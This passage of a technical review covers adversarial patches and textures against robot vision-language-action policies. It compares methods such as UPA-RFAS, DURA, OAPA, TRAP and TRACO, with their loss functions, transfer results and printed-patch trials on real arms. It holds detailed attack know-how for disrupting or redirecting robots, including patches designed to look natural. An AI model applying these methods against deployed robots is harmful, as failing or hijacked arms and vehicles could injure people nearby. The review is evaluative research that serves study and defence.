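| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| NIQE | how far the picture's statistics are from those of natural photographs |
| CLIP-Natural | whether an image-and-text model matches the picture to "natural photo" or "synthetic photo" |
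| DISTS | difference in structure and texture from the scene without a patch |
| SSIM | similarity in brightness, contrast and structure to the scene without a patch |
| Boundary seam energy | the jump in colour across the patch's edge |
| Patch total variation | differences between neighbouring pixels inside the patch |

Overall, scenes with DURA's patches were closer to the patch-free scene than those with UADA, UPA or TMA patches. This is good evidence that DURA's patches are smoother and have less obvious edges, but weaker evidence that people would ignore them. A plain grey square has a total variation of zero and would still look odd on a table. DISTS and SSIM measure how much the scene has changed, so even a harmless postcard would worsen both scores. Scoring the ordinary seed pictures in the same places would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the attack.

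Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, compared such scores with people's ratings of attacks painted on cars. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.46 for SSIM and only 0.11 for LPIPS, the score that Chen and colleagues use to argue that Tex3D looks better than flat patches. On 504 real photographs, the correlations were 0.36 for SSIM and −0.27 for LPIPS. Li, Zhang and colleagues advise against using either score to show that a physical attack looks natural. They suspect that adversarial patterns distort the features of the networks that compute some of these scores, which would be a problem for any score based on a neural network.

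Xia and colleagues used a detector that compares a scene's features with those of normal scenes. It flagged 45% of the scenes with their textures, compared with 97.5% to 100% of those with optimised patches. The textures were clearly better at evading the detector, but we can't infer from this whether people would find them suspicious.

### What people notice

Claims of naturalness often go untested. Li, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks and found that 20 emphasised how natural or stealthy their patterns were. Eleven of those 20 reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five had asked people. The same problem occurs in research on robots. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) describes its patches as "visually plausible" in the robot's surroundings, but the objective it gives for optimising them is only to maximise the error in the action.

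Li, Zhang and colleagues asked 126 people to view simulated street scenes for 2.5 seconds each and then rate their naturalness from 1 to 5. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural of five attacks averaged 2.77, although some of the five had been designed to blend in. Greater distance, brighter light and certain angles made the attacks look up to 35% more natural, while giving an attack a more suitable picture to imitate improved naturalness by 5% to 8%. A pattern that stands out in a close-up may attract much less attention from across a room.

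A low rating shows that people found the paintwork odd, not that they suspected an attack or would have done anything about it. The researchers had also asked participants to look for unnatural details, and people walking past a robot don't normally look for them.

A patch can be invisible to people, at least on a screen. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered photographs with the originals. They picked out the altered one in 4.2% of pairs when the patch came from a method designed to hide it, and in 94.5% when it came from a baseline method. Side-by-side comparison by people who know about such attacks is a demanding test, so the result is strong for digital pictures. It doesn't show that the patch would still work, or stay invisible, once printed and placed in front of a robot's camera.

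No published study appears to have tested whether people who work with robots notice adversarial patterns or remove them, so the claim that a person would see only a tablecloth or a decorated bowl is plausible but unproven. In a proper test, people would supervise a robot arm without being told about the attack. Some would have a cloth with the adversarial pattern, some an ordinary patterned cloth and some a plain one. The ordinary patterned cloth would show how often people blame a harmless object. The test would need to record what people do both before and after the robot starts to fail, because repeated failures may make them suspect a cloth they had ignored.

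## What must the attacker know about the robot?

Most of the near-total failures described so far came from attackers who could read every parameter of the policy. Someone who wants to disrupt a robot in a shop or warehouse will usually know less. They may know which public model its developers started from, own a robot of the same make, or have watched the robot work for a few seconds.

### Four levels of access in 2024

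Cheng and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker. They attacked OpenVLA and LLaRA, a VLA trained from the public image-and-text model LLaVA. The table gives average failure rates in per cent.

| Level | Model used to make the patch | Images and prompts used | LLaRA | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no patch | – | – | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| black box | the VLA's base model | ordinary photographs, general questions | 17.4 | 40.8 |
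| robotic black box | the VLA's base model | the same, plus robot scenes and instructions | 19.3 | 38.3 |
| grey box | the VLA itself | ordinary photographs, general questions | 20.5 | – |
| white box | the VLA itself | all of the above | 94.5 | 100 |

The grey-box attacker could read all of LLaRA's parameters, but a patch optimised on ordinary photographs was little more effective than one made on the base model. Evidently, neither access to the model nor images like those the robot sees helped much without the other.

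Cheng and colleagues also concluded that patches made on a base model transfer to the VLA, but their evidence is weak. LLaRA's failure rate rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and they tested no harmless patch for comparison. OpenVLA's average failure rate did not rise. Under the black-box patch, its rate fell from 55% to 5% on one task and rose from 10% to 50% on another, which looks more like chance than an effect of the patch. Later attacks, designed to transfer, have transferred considerably better.

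### A close relative as the surrogate

Companies often fine-tune a public model, and an attacker can download the same one. Fine-tuning alone gives little protection against a patch made with the original model. UPA-RFAS, the attack in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, used the original OpenVLA to make a patch that cut the average success rate of the four versions fine-tuned on LIBERO from 76.5% to 2.75%.

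OpenVLA-OFT is harder to reach because its developers also changed the training recipe. UPA-RFAS relies on the similarity of the two models' image features. When the researchers compared features computed from the same pictures, one linear map from the surrogate's features accounted for about 65% of the variation in the target's. They therefore assume that

$$f_{\text{target}}(x) = f_{\text{surrogate}}(x)\,A + e(x)$$

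where $A$ is a fixed matrix and the remainder $e$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$ when the patch appears. If the patch shifts the surrogate's features by $\Delta z$, it shifts the target's by some $\Delta g$ with

$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the factor by which $A$ scales the direction it shrinks most. With a shift of 10, a factor of 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the target's features must move by at least 4. With a factor of 0.05, the bound is −0.5, so it no longer guarantees any movement. The paper supports its assumption with correlations for the directions that the two models share best, but the bound depends on the worst one. The mathematics therefore motivates the attack but does not guarantee that it transfers.

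The patch's objective has several parts:

- Two feature losses push the features of each patched image away from those of the clean image. One rewards the size of the shift. The other resembles EDPA's contrastive loss, but compares different images in a batch instead of squares within one image.
- An inner loop adds an invisible change of at most 2/255 to each training image to counteract the patch, and the patch then has to overcome it. Attacks on image classifiers transfer better from surrogates trained to resist attack, and this imitates such a surrogate without the cost of retraining a VLA.
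- An attention loss looks at the 30% of instruction words that attend most to the clean image, and rewards the patch for increasing its share of their attention.
- A meaning loss pulls the patch's average vector $v$ towards vectors $p_k$ for words such as "put", "open" and "left", and away from the vector $t$ of the whole instruction. The attack maximises

$$\log\sum_k \exp\left(\frac{v\cdot p_k}{0.3}\right) - 0.5\; v\cdot t$$

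The table gives failure rates in per cent. "Simulation" means the surrogate used data from LIBERO's Long suite, and "recordings" means it used recordings of real robots. All tests took place in simulation.

| Target | No patch | Best older attack, simulation | UPA-RFAS, simulation | Best older attack, recordings | UPA-RFAS, recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 1.8 | 58.8 | 94.3 | 35.0 | 59.8 |
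| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 3.0 | 39.3 | 56.5 | 15.5 | 38.5 |
| π0 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 16.5 |

UPA-RFAS is clearly the strongest of these attacks on OpenVLA's close relatives, though the tests on these targets included no harmless patch for comparison. It made them fail in 56.5% of attempts on average, but the rate varied widely between suites. The model for Long, the suite on which the surrogate was trained, failed in 97% of attempts, while the models for the other three suites failed in 34% to 57%. UADA caused about as many failures on Long.

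Nearly all of the transfer comes from the feature losses. With the surrogate trained on recordings, removing both feature losses lowered OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate from 38.5% to 14.3%. Removing any one of the inner loop, the attention loss or the meaning loss lowered it by only 0.8 to 2 percentage points. Each figure comes from 400 attempts, so differences this small could be due to chance. Changing the words used in the meaning loss had a larger effect than removing the loss. The failure rate was 28.8% with only verbs and 25.0% with only directions, compared with 36.5% without the loss.

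The failure rate rose with patch size, from 20.3% when the patch covered 3% of the image to 38.5% at 5%, 61.0% at 7% and 79.3% at 10%.

### Only the public base model

Pang and colleagues assume an attacker who has no robot policy at all, just the public image-and-text model from which its developers started. OpenVLA and UniVLA both descend from a model called Prismatic-7B. One of their losses disturbs the image vectors that this model's projector passes to the language model. Another works further along, in the middle layers. For a word $q$ from the instruction, such as the name of the object, it scores how strongly the vector $h_i$ of image square $i$ points towards that word in the model's own output vocabulary:

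$$s_i(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{norm}(h_i)\cdot w_{q,k}$$

The model splits the word into $N$ pieces, and the $w_{q,k}$ are the vocabulary vectors of those pieces. The attack lowers these scores, so the squares showing the bowl no longer signal "bowl".

One study tested how closely the surrogate must match the target by making patches on three public models and trying them on OpenVLA. Patches made on Prismatic-7B, which shares OpenVLA's language model and vision encoder, caused it to fail in 66.8% of attempts. The failure rate was 56.2% with patches from LLaVA-1.5, which has the same language model but a different vision encoder. With patches from PaliGemma, which differs in both, it was 51.3%, almost the same as the 51.0% under random noise. Sharing the language model therefore helps somewhat, but most of the benefit comes from sharing the vision encoder as well.

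The choice of robot images made almost no difference. Patches optimised on real recordings caused a 67.1% failure rate in LIBERO, compared with 66.8% for patches optimised on LIBERO itself. An attacker may therefore need pictures of robots at work, but not of the target's own tasks.

The attack hardly worked on π0.5, even when the surrogate was PaliGemma, π0.5's base model. Failure rates were 6.1% to 7.8%, compared with 5.4% under noise. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because π0.5's training changed much of the base model and because the repeated steps of flow matching smooth out disturbances. The smoothing explanation is hard to reconcile with DRIFT, in which early errors grew during those steps, and with the strong transfer to π0 described below. The extent of retraining seems the more likely cause.

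### A surrogate from another family

In an early test, Wang and colleagues made patches using OpenVLA and pasted them into the top-left corner of LLaRA's images in the VIMA simulator. The table gives LLaRA's failure rates in per cent at four levels of difficulty.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no patch | 10.0 | 11.9 | 20.8 | 66.2 |
| most effective patch | 16.3 | 27.2 | 29.2 | 76.4 |

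The increases of 6 to 15 percentage points are modest, and it is impossible to tell how much of them the optimisation caused because no harmless patch was tested in the same corner. UPA-RFAS added only 6 to 8.5 points on π0. In the independent test of Tex3D, the attack barely transferred from OpenVLA-OFT to π0 and π0.5.

The Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA) of Liu, Lin and colleagues transfers much better. Its surrogate is FastWAM, a world action model, which is a policy that also learns to model how the scene will change. The patch targets the last hidden layer of the part of FastWAM that generates actions. This layer outputs 32 vectors, one for each movement in the chunk, which FastWAM then converts into movements.

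The program runs FastWAM with and without the patch, using the same instruction, joint readings and starting noise. With $H_c$ as the 32 vectors from the clean images and $H_p$ as those from the patched ones, Liu, Lin and colleagues maximise one of two distances:

$$D_R = \frac{\text{RMS}(H_p-H_c)}{\text{RMS}(H_c)}, \qquad D_C = 1-\cos(H_p,H_c)$$

RMS is the root mean square, a measure of typical size. If the patch doubles every value, $D_R$ is 1 but $D_C$ is 0, because the direction has not changed. If it turns the vectors by 60 degrees without changing their length, $D_R$ is again 1, but $D_C$ is 0.5.

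Neither distance specifies a wrong action, so one patch can be optimised on tasks that need different movements. Each of the 8,000 updates combines one recorded moment from each of the ten Long tasks. The patch lies under the first movable object named in the instruction, and the program randomly varies the patch's rotation, brightness and contrast. Liu, Lin and colleagues made a separate patch for each distance, then tested both patches on FastWAM and on four policies they had not used in the optimisation. They also remade UPA-RFAS and DRIFT patches on FastWAM and put them in the same places. The table shows failure rates in per cent, each from 400 attempts.

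| Policy | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS | DRIFT | OAPA, $D_R$ | OAPA, $D_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 4.5 | 37.8 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 64.8 | 67.5 |
| LaWAM | 1.0 | 7.8 | 19.0 | 44.0 | 58.3 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 55.0 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8 | 12.5 | 33.8 | 44.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 7.0 | 23.8 | 51.0 | 65.3 | 75.8 | 74.0 |

LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are also world action models, but OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are VLAs. π0 failed even more often than the surrogate. On average, the optimised patches raised the failure rate well above that of a random patch on all five policies.

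However, the effect varies greatly between suites. Cosmos Policy failed in 92% to 93% of attempts on Object, where a random patch caused no failures, but in only 18% to 26% on Spatial, where a random patch caused failures in 11%. On Spatial, the $D_R$ patch made FastWAM fail slightly less often than a random patch did (42% against 45%), even though it had been optimised on FastWAM.

The attacker in these tests also used the simulator's exact camera positions, depths and object locations in the optimisation. All five policies had been trained on LIBERO tasks, so shared training scenes may explain some of the transfer between such different designs. Testing policies trained on other data would show how much.

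In the object-switching test, which used six tasks from Long, the robots failed almost every time, but they usually handled the first object correctly before reaching the one with the patch. π0 handled the first object correctly in only 38 of 60 failures under the $D_R$ patch, so on that model the patch often disrupted handling of the first object as well as the chosen one.

This test had no clean runs and no runs with a random patch. Across Long, a random patch under the first object made FastWAM fail in 58% of attempts and π0 in 56%, so putting any printed square under an object probably accounts for part of the result. The pattern also matters, because a UPA-RFAS patch under the same second objects caused 210 failures in 300 attempts, while the two OAPA patches caused 290 and 293.

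### Why do results for UPA-RFAS differ so much?

In Han and colleagues' comparison with DURA, UPA-RFAS made π0-FAST fail in 26.0% of attempts. That is only slightly more than the 20.8% under an unoptimised patch and far below the 94.3% in the original UPA-RFAS paper. The table compares the published failure rates, in per cent.

| Study | Surrogate | Target | No patch | Harmless patch | UPA-RFAS |
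|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | 1.8 | – | 94.3 |
| | OpenVLA | π0 | 8.0 | – | 14.0 |
| Han and colleagues | not named | π0-FAST | 14.5 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | FastWAM | π0 | 7.0 | 23.8 | 51.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | Prismatic-7B | OpenVLA | 31.3 | 51.0 | 58.5 |
| | PaliGemma | π0.5 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The choice of target explains most of the apparent conflict. The 94.3% figure was measured on a model closely related to the surrogate. On π0, the original paper found an increase of only 6 percentage points over no patch, less than the 11.5 points Han and colleagues found on π0-FAST.

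Patch placement probably explains much of the higher figure from Liu, Lin and colleagues. They put the patch under the object to be grasped, where even a random patch made π0 fail in 23.8% of attempts. The original tests used fixed spots chosen to keep the patch off the objects, and Pang and colleagues placed theirs at random. Size may also contribute, since the failure rate rose steeply as the patch grew from 3% to 10% of the image. Pang and colleagues also had to switch off the attention and meaning losses, but this is unlikely to have mattered much, since the original attack worked almost as well without either of them.

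UPA-RFAS is a serious threat to policies closely related to its surrogate. Against less closely related policies, only patches placed under the object have shown a large effect.

### Queries without parameters

An attacker who can query the policy does not need a related surrogate model. DURA's query-based patch caused a 100% failure rate on π0-FAST, compared with 26.0% for UPA-RFAS.

Queries still require a good deal of access. The attacker has to give the policy their own images and read the exact actions it returns, which they cannot do just by watching the robot. Someone who owns the same product might manage it. At OpenVLA's speed of about six answers a second, DURA's 204,800 queries would take nine and a half hours, and longer if each version of the patch has to be tried on several frames. A company that runs its policy on its own servers could notice so many unusual requests. As Pang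 and colleagues point out, monitoring queries would not reveal an attack made entirely on a public base model, because the attacker never contacts the robot.

### A short view of the robot at work

The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks*, limits what the attacker sees of the task instead of what they know about the model. The attacker makes one fixed patch from the opening frames in three steps:

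1. In the last available frame, find the block of three by three image squares that receives the most attention from the instruction's words. The patch goes there and covers 42 by 42 pixels, about 3.5% of the image.
2. Take the gripper's path so far and extend it in 100 random directions. Fit a smooth curve $r(t)$ to each extended path and compute its curvature,

$$\kappa(t) = \frac{\|r'(t)\times r''(t)\|}{\|r'(t)\|^3}$$

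which is 0 for a straight line and 10 per metre for a circle with a radius of 10 cm. Keep the direction $d^{*}$ that adds the sharpest bend.

3. Optimise the patch to pull the policy's movements towards $d^{*}$, and to shift the point in the image where attention from each noun is centred.

With $c_{n,t}$ and $\hat{c}_{n,t}$ as the centres of attention for noun $n$ in frame $t$ without and with the patch, and $\hat{u}_t$ as the direction of the policy's movement under attack, the loss to minimise over $K$ frames is

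$$-\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_n \|\hat{c}_{n,t}-c_{n,t}\|^2 \;-\; 12\sum_{t=1}^{K}\cos(\hat{u}_t, d^{*})$$

OpenVLA's failure rates, in per cent, rose as the attacker saw more of the task, up to about 30 frames:

| Frames seen | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4 | 83.2 | 47.0 | 71.0 |
| 20 | 70.4 | 86.4 | 60.2 | 73.8 |
| 30 | 73.8 | 90.7 | 72.8 | 86.6 |
| 40 | 72.4 | 89.7 | 71.7 | 89.1 |

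Thirty frames are at most 14% of the longest permitted run on Spatial and 6% on Long, so a patch can evidently keep working long after the scenes used to make it. With 30 frames, leaving out either of the loss's two parts lowered the failure rate by 10 to 28 percentage points. The attack also made Hume, a VLA with a different design, fail in 82% to 86% of attempts.

The main tables include neither clean runs nor a harmless patch. This omission matters especially here because the attack places its patch where the policy's attention is highest, often on or near the object needed for the task. A grey square in the same place might cause many of these failures by hiding something. Placing the patch by attention worked better than placing it at random, but a grey square placed by attention would also cause more failures than one placed at random.

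A short view also doesn't let the attacker act during the same run. Making a patch took 47 to 53 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. At six steps a second, even the longest runs on Spatial, Object and Goal end within 50 seconds, so the patch would be ready too late, even before it is printed. The attacker would have to use it the next time the robot does the task. They would also need the policy's attention maps and gradients, and Wang and colleagues state that their method does not cover fully black-box policies.

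### Closed commercial policies

None of these studies names a closed commercial robot policy as its target. The researchers could run all the named targets themselves, including π0 and π0.5, which come from a company but can be downloaded. In the transfer tests, the researchers built the attack without using the target's parameters, but they still knew the benchmark and usually the target's model family. Pang and colleagues expect their attack to be much less of a threat if developers conceal which base model they used.

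## What happens with real robots and printed patterns?

When a pattern is pasted into a simulated image, the policy receives exactly the colours that the optimisation chose. With a printed pattern, the printer, lighting, camera lens and viewing angle can all change what the policy receives, and the arm or other objects may hide part of the pattern. At least eight studies have tried printed patterns on real robots. The patterns often work, though usually less well than in simulation, and some of the published figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

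### From the file to the camera image

A patch's colours change when it is printed and seen through a camera. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and the lighting and camera alter the colours further. Huang and colleagues, whose TRAP attack replaces a policy's reasoning, found that patches optimised only on digital colours generally stopped working once printed. They therefore printed a board of reference colours, photographed it under real conditions, and trained a neural network with only 387 parameters to predict the photographed colour from the original. The correction is specific to one printer, camera and lighting setup, so the attacker needs to know the robot's surroundings fairly well.

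Perspective comes next. A point $(u,v)$ on a flat patch appears at the pixel $(x,y)$ given by

$$\lambda\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{pmatrix} = H\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

where $H$ is a 3 by 3 matrix that depends on where the patch and the camera are, and $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the last entry on the left equal 1. Suppose the bottom row of $H$ is (0, 0.5, 1) and the other two rows leave $u$ and $v$ as they are. For a square with sides of length 1, the near corners (0, 0) and (1, 0) stay in place. The far corners have $\lambda = 1.5$, so (1, 1) moves to about (0.67, 0.67), and the far edge looks two-thirds as long as the near one. The rotations and slants that Wang and colleagues used to prepare their UADA patches always keep opposite edges equally long, so they can't imitate this.

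With $c$ as the colour correction, $W_H$ as the change of perspective and $M$ as the mask that marks the patch's place in the image $x$, the picture used during optimisation becomes

$$x' = x\odot(1-M) + M\odot W_H\big(c(\delta)\big)$$

The gradient can pass back through both steps to the patch $\delta$. Expectation over transformation (EOT) then uses random changes to account for deviations from this one estimate. In Tex3D, the texture attack of Chen and colleagues, these include changes in object pose, viewpoint, distance, brightness, contrast and blur.

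A single $H$ is enough when neither the camera nor the patch moves. A camera on the robot's wrist needs a new $H$ whenever the arm moves. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), a study of adversarial three-dimensional objects, argues that this makes flat patches much less effective against wrist cameras.

Low image resolution also removes fine detail. OpenVLA's input image is 224 pixels wide, so if the camera sees one metre of table, each pixel covers about 4.5 mm and an 18 cm patch is only 40 pixels across. Detail smaller than a pixel blurs into an average. Huang and colleagues penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, partly to make a patch look natural, and this also helps by making the patch depend less on fine detail. When they raised the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 100, the share of fine detail in the patch fell from 0.283 to 0.004.

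Hiding even the edge of a patch can ruin it. In simulation, Huang and colleagues covered a tenth of the patch's area along its edge, and the robot still carried out the attacker's task in 62.9% of attempts with InstructVLA and 44.4% with MolmoAct, but only 8.6% with GraspVLA. With a quarter covered, the rates were 17.1% for InstructVLA and zero for the other two. (InstructVLA's 62.9% is well above its overall average without any covering, so this test evidently used a task on which the attack works well.)

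Finally, someone has to put the print in the right place. In the simulated tests of Liu, Lin and colleagues, a patch did the most harm under the object that the robot had to grasp. When the same optimised patch was at the lower left or lower right of the table, π0 failed in only 27.3% and 23.0% of attempts, respectively, about as often as it did with random colours under the object.

### The trials on real robots

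In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested a printed patch meant to make a robot pick up an object chosen by the attacker. The table lists the trials with published numbers. A dash means the main results include no figure for the robot without the pattern.

| Study and pattern | Robot | Task | Attempts | Without the pattern | With the pattern |
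|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, UADA patch | UR10e arm, one fixed webcam | grasping, placing, manipulating | 100 over three tasks | – | "attack success" above 43% |
| Wang and colleagues, patch made from a task's opening frames | ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro arm, one overhead camera | bottle into pot | 50 per condition | 28% fail | 88% fail |
| | | toy tiger from one bowl to another | 50 per condition | 42% fail | 92% fail |
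| Chen and colleagues, 3D-printed textures | Franka arm, one camera | pick and place | 100 per task | – | 66.8–67.6% fail |
| the same, flat patch | | | | – | 40.8–50.8% fail |
| the same, flat patch with EOT | | | | – | 49.8–56.6% fail |
| Huang and colleagues, flat patch | Franka arm, front and side cameras | told to pick up a carrot, attacker wants a knife | 15 | – | 5 pick up the knife |
| the same, two tablecloths | | | 50 per cloth | – | 19 and 17 pick up the knife |
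| Ye and colleagues, patch on a wall | SO-101 arm | attacker wants a different object | 15 per condition | 100% and 93.3% succeed | 8 pick up the attacker's object |

The trials on the ROKAE arm are the best evidence that a printed patch can disrupt a real robot, because they include runs without the patch. The failure rate rose by 60 percentage points on one task and 50 on the other, far more than chance could explain with 50 attempts per condition. In simulation, the same attack raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from about 24% to 81.0% when the attacker saw 30 frames. That is an increase of about 57 points, so printing seems to have weakened the attack very little.

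Wang and colleagues (2026) made the attack easier, though, by mounting the 18 cm patch on a rigid support that kept it roughly facing the camera, which removes most of the perspective problem. They didn't test a harmless print on the same support. In the simulated controls, harmless patches accounted for at most 56% of the increase in failures. If the same were true for the real robot, the pattern itself would still have added about 26 and 22 percentage points.

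### What does the 43% measure?

The 43% figure for the UR10e is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues describe it in two ways. They call it an "attack success rate" in their results, but in their introduction they report increases in failure rates of 100% in simulation and 43% on the real robot. The 100% can't be an increase, because OpenVLA already failed in 23.5% of simulated attempts without a patch, so its failure rate could rise by at most 76.5 percentage points. It must be the failure rate under attack, and the 43% probably is too.

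On that reading, the missing baseline matters a lot. With no patch present, OpenVLA failed in 28% and 42% of attempts on the ROKAE arm. The robots and tasks differ, so we can't subtract one study's baseline from the other's result, but a failure rate of 43% might be only slightly above normal. Wang and colleagues also saw erratic movements when the attack succeeded, which they consider dangerous to people nearby. These movements are some evidence that the patch had an effect, but they don't show how often it did.

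For comparison, Chen and colleagues printed flat patches made with the same general method, which led to similar failure rates. All these rates are well below the near-total failures in simulation. One likely reason is the narrow range of transformations used to prepare the patches, since adding EOT raised the failure rates from 40.8–50.8% to 49.8–56.6%.

### Textures and flat patches on the same arm

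Chen and colleagues made both the ordinary objects and their adversarial versions with a 3D printer. They varied positions between runs, and the failure rate with the textures changed by less than one percentage point, while the rate with flat patches varied by ten. This agrees with their simulated result that a texture tolerates changes of geometry better. (With 100 attempts per task, a rate such as 66.8% has to be an average over several tasks.)

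The texture caused 10 to 18 percentage points more failures than the flat patch with EOT, depending on which ends of the two ranges are compared. That difference is better evidence than the 67% failure rate, because the main results compare the attacks with one another and not with the ordinary printed objects. The 67% is also lower than the rate in simulation, where Tex3D made OpenVLA fail in 88.1% of attempts.

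### Steering a real arm

A missing baseline matters less for TRAP because, although a robot may drop a carrot for many reasons, it will seldom pick up a knife instead by accident.

With a 20 cm patch uncovered on the table, Huang and colleagues changed the policy's reasoning for at least one step in 13 of 15 attempts. The robot completed the attacker's task in five attempts (33%), less than half the 75.8% rate for GraspVLA in simulation. However, 15 attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and five successes are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 62%.

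The tablecloths measured 57 by 43 cm and had objects standing on them. They worked about as often as the uncovered patch, with 19 successes in 50 for a pattern optimised pixel by pixel and 17 in 50 for a more natural-looking one produced by an image network. This is surprising because covering the central tenth of the patch had reduced the attack's success on GraspVLA to zero in simulation. The cloth has about six times the area of the smaller patch, which probably makes up for what the objects cover. Huang and colleagues also show the attack working when objects are moved, added or removed, under different lighting, and with a second pair of objects, a computer mouse and scissors, but they give no success rates for these variations.

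They identify two main causes of failure. When the arm moved a long way, the camera image no longer resembled the frames used for optimisation. GraspVLA also generates its movements from random noise, which made the outcome even less predictable. In other attempts, the policy drew its box around the patch instead of the knife, possibly because the pattern had taken on some of the green knife's texture.

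Ye and colleagues tackle the first cause with a method called TRACO. An ordinary targeted attack copies the actions from a recording in which the robot performs the attacker's task. Once the patch changes the arm's path, however, the recorded actions may be wrong for the position that the arm has actually reached. TRACO therefore repeats a cycle:

1. Run the policy with the current patch and the user's real instruction, and save the states that the robot reaches.
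2. At selected states, remove the patch and give the policy the attacker's instruction instead. Its answer is the action to aim for from that position.
3. Adjust the patch until the policy gives similar answers with the patch in view and the user's instruction, then run it again.

To select the states, TRACO compares the gripper's position with a successful run of the attacker's task at fixed checkpoints. The last checkpoint before the two runs part is the frontier. With $\bar{\ell}_F$ as the average error at the frontier and $\bar{\ell}_P$ as the average error at the earlier checkpoints, the attack minimises

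$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{\ell}_F^{\,2} + \bar{\ell}_P^{\,2}\right)$$

If the error is 0.6 at the frontier, where the robot gets stuck, and 0.2 at an earlier step, a small improvement at the frontier lowers the loss three times as much as an equal improvement at the earlier step. The optimisation therefore focuses mainly on the frontier, but undoing the steps that led there would still raise the loss.

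The SO-101 arm picked up the attacker's object in 8 of 15 attempts, compared with 4 of 15 for an earlier method. That difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that printed patterns can make robots complete the wrong task, since two groups, using different arms and policies, each did this in roughly a third to a half of attempts. Both groups had full access to the policy's parameters.

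### Demonstrations without rates

Han and colleagues tested DURA, their natural-looking patch, on a Franka arm with one fixed camera. The robot was supposed to put a slice of bread into a basket. When they brought the printed patch into view, the arm stopped. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they brought it back. They also report that the arm wrongly moved forward in one case. They don't give the number of attempts or a success rate. The columns headed "Physical" in their tables contain simulated results.

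Switching the patch on and off within one run is still a useful test because the robot, lighting and task stay the same. An unrelated failure would be unlikely to start and stop with the patch each time. However, the test lacks a comparison with a harmless card brought into view in the same way, and the sudden appearance of a new object might also make the arm hesitate.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* tested its attack, UPA-RFAS, on three tasks, three times each, without access to the attacked model's parameters, and the robot failed every time. If that makes nine attempts in all, the true failure rate could still be as low as about 72%. The patch also worked at different positions, but this finding is based on three trials, which are weak evidence against the large effect of placement that Liu, Lin and colleagues found in simulation.

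Liu, Lin and colleagues also printed both of their patches and report that each disrupted a real robot. They put the set-up and detailed results in a supplement, so the paper's main evidence is its simulations.

### How far the trials reach

All the robots in the table are single arms doing short tasks with a few objects. The cameras, where the studies describe them, are fixed, and there is usually one per robot. The researchers chose the scene, the print and its position. Anyone can download the parameters of the victim models that the studies name. A warehouse robot with a wrist camera, changing daylight and a privately trained policy would differ in all these respects.

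Some of the differences would make an attack harder, but others might not. A private policy may be based on a public one, and a robot that repeats one task all day gives an attacker many chances to find a good spot for a patch. The trials show that prints can disrupt or redirect some real robots under favourable conditions, but there is no basis yet for estimating how often an attack would work at an unfamiliar site.

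### From a wrong output to a wrong outcome

Even when an attack causes the policy to make bad decisions, a real robot can partly compensate for them. *When Robots Obey the Patch* names two things that help: software that smooths the arm's path, and mechanical redundancy, meaning that the arm can often reach the same position in more than one way.

Road vehicles have more of these buffers. One is a memory for detected signs, which probably helped commercial cars withstand most of the published sign attacks. A car's behaviour depends on several components and on what they detect over time, so fooling the sign classifier once is often not enough to change it.

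TRAP reports a similar gap for a robot arm. The attack worked at least once on the policy's reasoning in 87% of attempts, but it worked on the robot's final behavior in 33%. A VLA may have fewer intermediate steps that could weaken an attack than a car does, because one network computes the movement directly from the picture. But the attacker still has to keep control from the first movement to the last.

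An attack that needs only a brief error has an easier job. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes one against stereo vision, which uses two cameras side by side to estimate distance. The closer an object is, the further its position shifts between the two pictures. With $f$ as the focal length in pixels, $B$ as the distance between the cameras and $d$ as the shift in pixels, the object's distance is

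$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

With two cameras 12 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 12 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. It would then measure a shift of 15 pixels, which puts the object at 8 metres, or 5 pixels, which puts it at 24 metres.

Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following vehicle's perception system judged part of the vehicle ahead to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers tested in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled site, and found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The university's announcement gives no success rate.

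Unlike an adversarial patch, this pattern doesn't have to be computed for a particular network. It works because repeated shapes are ambiguous, and Rampazzi points out that the effect can also occur naturally. It still shows that a visual pattern can affect a vehicle's behaviour and not just one component's output. In traffic, one unnecessary hard brake may be enough to cause a rear-end collision.

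### Has anyone attacked a deployed robot this way?

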